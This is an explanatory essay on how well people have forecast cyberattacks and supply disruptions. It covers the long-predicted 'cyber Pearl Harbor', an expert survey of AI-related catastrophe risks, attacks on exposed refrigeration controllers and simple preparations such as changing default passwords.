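Americans have been expecting a digital Pearl Harbor for 35 years. The security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an electronic Pearl Harbor in 1991. In October 2012, while urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta spoke of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Since then, the United States has not suffered an attack that fits his description.

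The 14 quiet years count against the more frightening forecasts, though less than critics sometimes suggest. If the yearly risk had been 20 per cent, there would have been only about a 4 per cent chance of 14 quiet years, so an estimate that high was almost certainly wrong. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would have been about half, so the record is compatible with a risk that most people would want to do something about. The record also comes mainly from years in which hackers had to work without help from AI.

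Forecasters have done worse at imagining the form of an attack. Few people worried about a small Ukrainian accounting software company before its software spread NotPetya around the world. A poll taken days before Romania's election badly underestimated support for the candidate who won the first round. In 2022, experts expected a wave of major cyberattacks on Kyiv that mostly did not happen. Forecasters tend to picture a single large attack on an obviously important target, but the attacks that succeeded usually reached their victims through things few people had thought about, such as a tax program or the defrost cycle of a freezer.

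Mundane warnings were more often right. The researchers who reported exposed supermarket freezers in 2019 were correct, but nobody was obliged to act on their findings. That problem is probably easier to fix than false predictions.

### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to estimate the risks from AI over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. They classed an outcome as "catastrophic" if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

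| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 if policies stay the same | With practical, affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (range 15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (range 12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

The second row is close to the AI race, since it covers developers and states that release unsafe systems to get ahead. The experts thought precautions could remove more than half of that risk.

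These numbers are the experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn that nobody has calibrated them against real events. There are no past AI catastrophes to calibrate them with. The definition of catastrophe also matters. It would take about ten NotPetyas to reach the $100 billion threshold, while even the least costly version of the Lloyd's blackout would easily exceed it. The first row includes biological and other weapons, so it can't be compared directly with a forecast about hacking. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for a far worse outcome, about 800 million deaths.

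The experts rated information, finance and national security among the most vulnerable sectors. They rated food services and agriculture lower, less than a year before the attacks on refrigeration. This is not quite a failed prediction, because the question was about risks from AI and nobody has shown that the refrigeration hackers used it. But the ratings suggest that specialists judge a sector's vulnerability by how much AI it uses, while an attacker may care more about whether its systems still have their original passwords.

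### What people can foresee

Some conditions for disruption are easy to observe, even when the disruption itself is hard to foresee. Anyone can search the internet for exposed equipment, as companies already do, and see how many controllers of a given model are online and whether that number is falling. Trade figures show where buyers depend on too few suppliers, as they did with Chinese rare earths. Political tension is often public and sometimes tied to a known date. For example, the suspension of China's wider rare-earth controls runs out on 10 January 2027, so companies that need dysprosium can plan for that date.

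In September 2026 a careful observer could have known that many refrigeration controllers in Europe were open to the internet, that shops relied on a few models of controller, that Iran was at war, and that a group tied to its Revolutionary Guard had scanned industrial equipment in France that April. Even after putting these facts together, the observer would have had trouble naming the target. If 50 kinds of equipment, from lifts to greenhouse heaters, were equally exposed, guessing freezers would have had a 2 per cent chance of being right.

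The observer did not need to guess which of the 50 kinds of equipment Iran preferred, because changing the password on all of them would have been easier. The shared supplier's customers can also prepare without guessing, by planning how they would work for a week without the supplier and then testing the plan for a day. A water company that practises running its pumps by hand will be better prepared whether its computers stop because of Volt Typhoon, a bad update or a storm.
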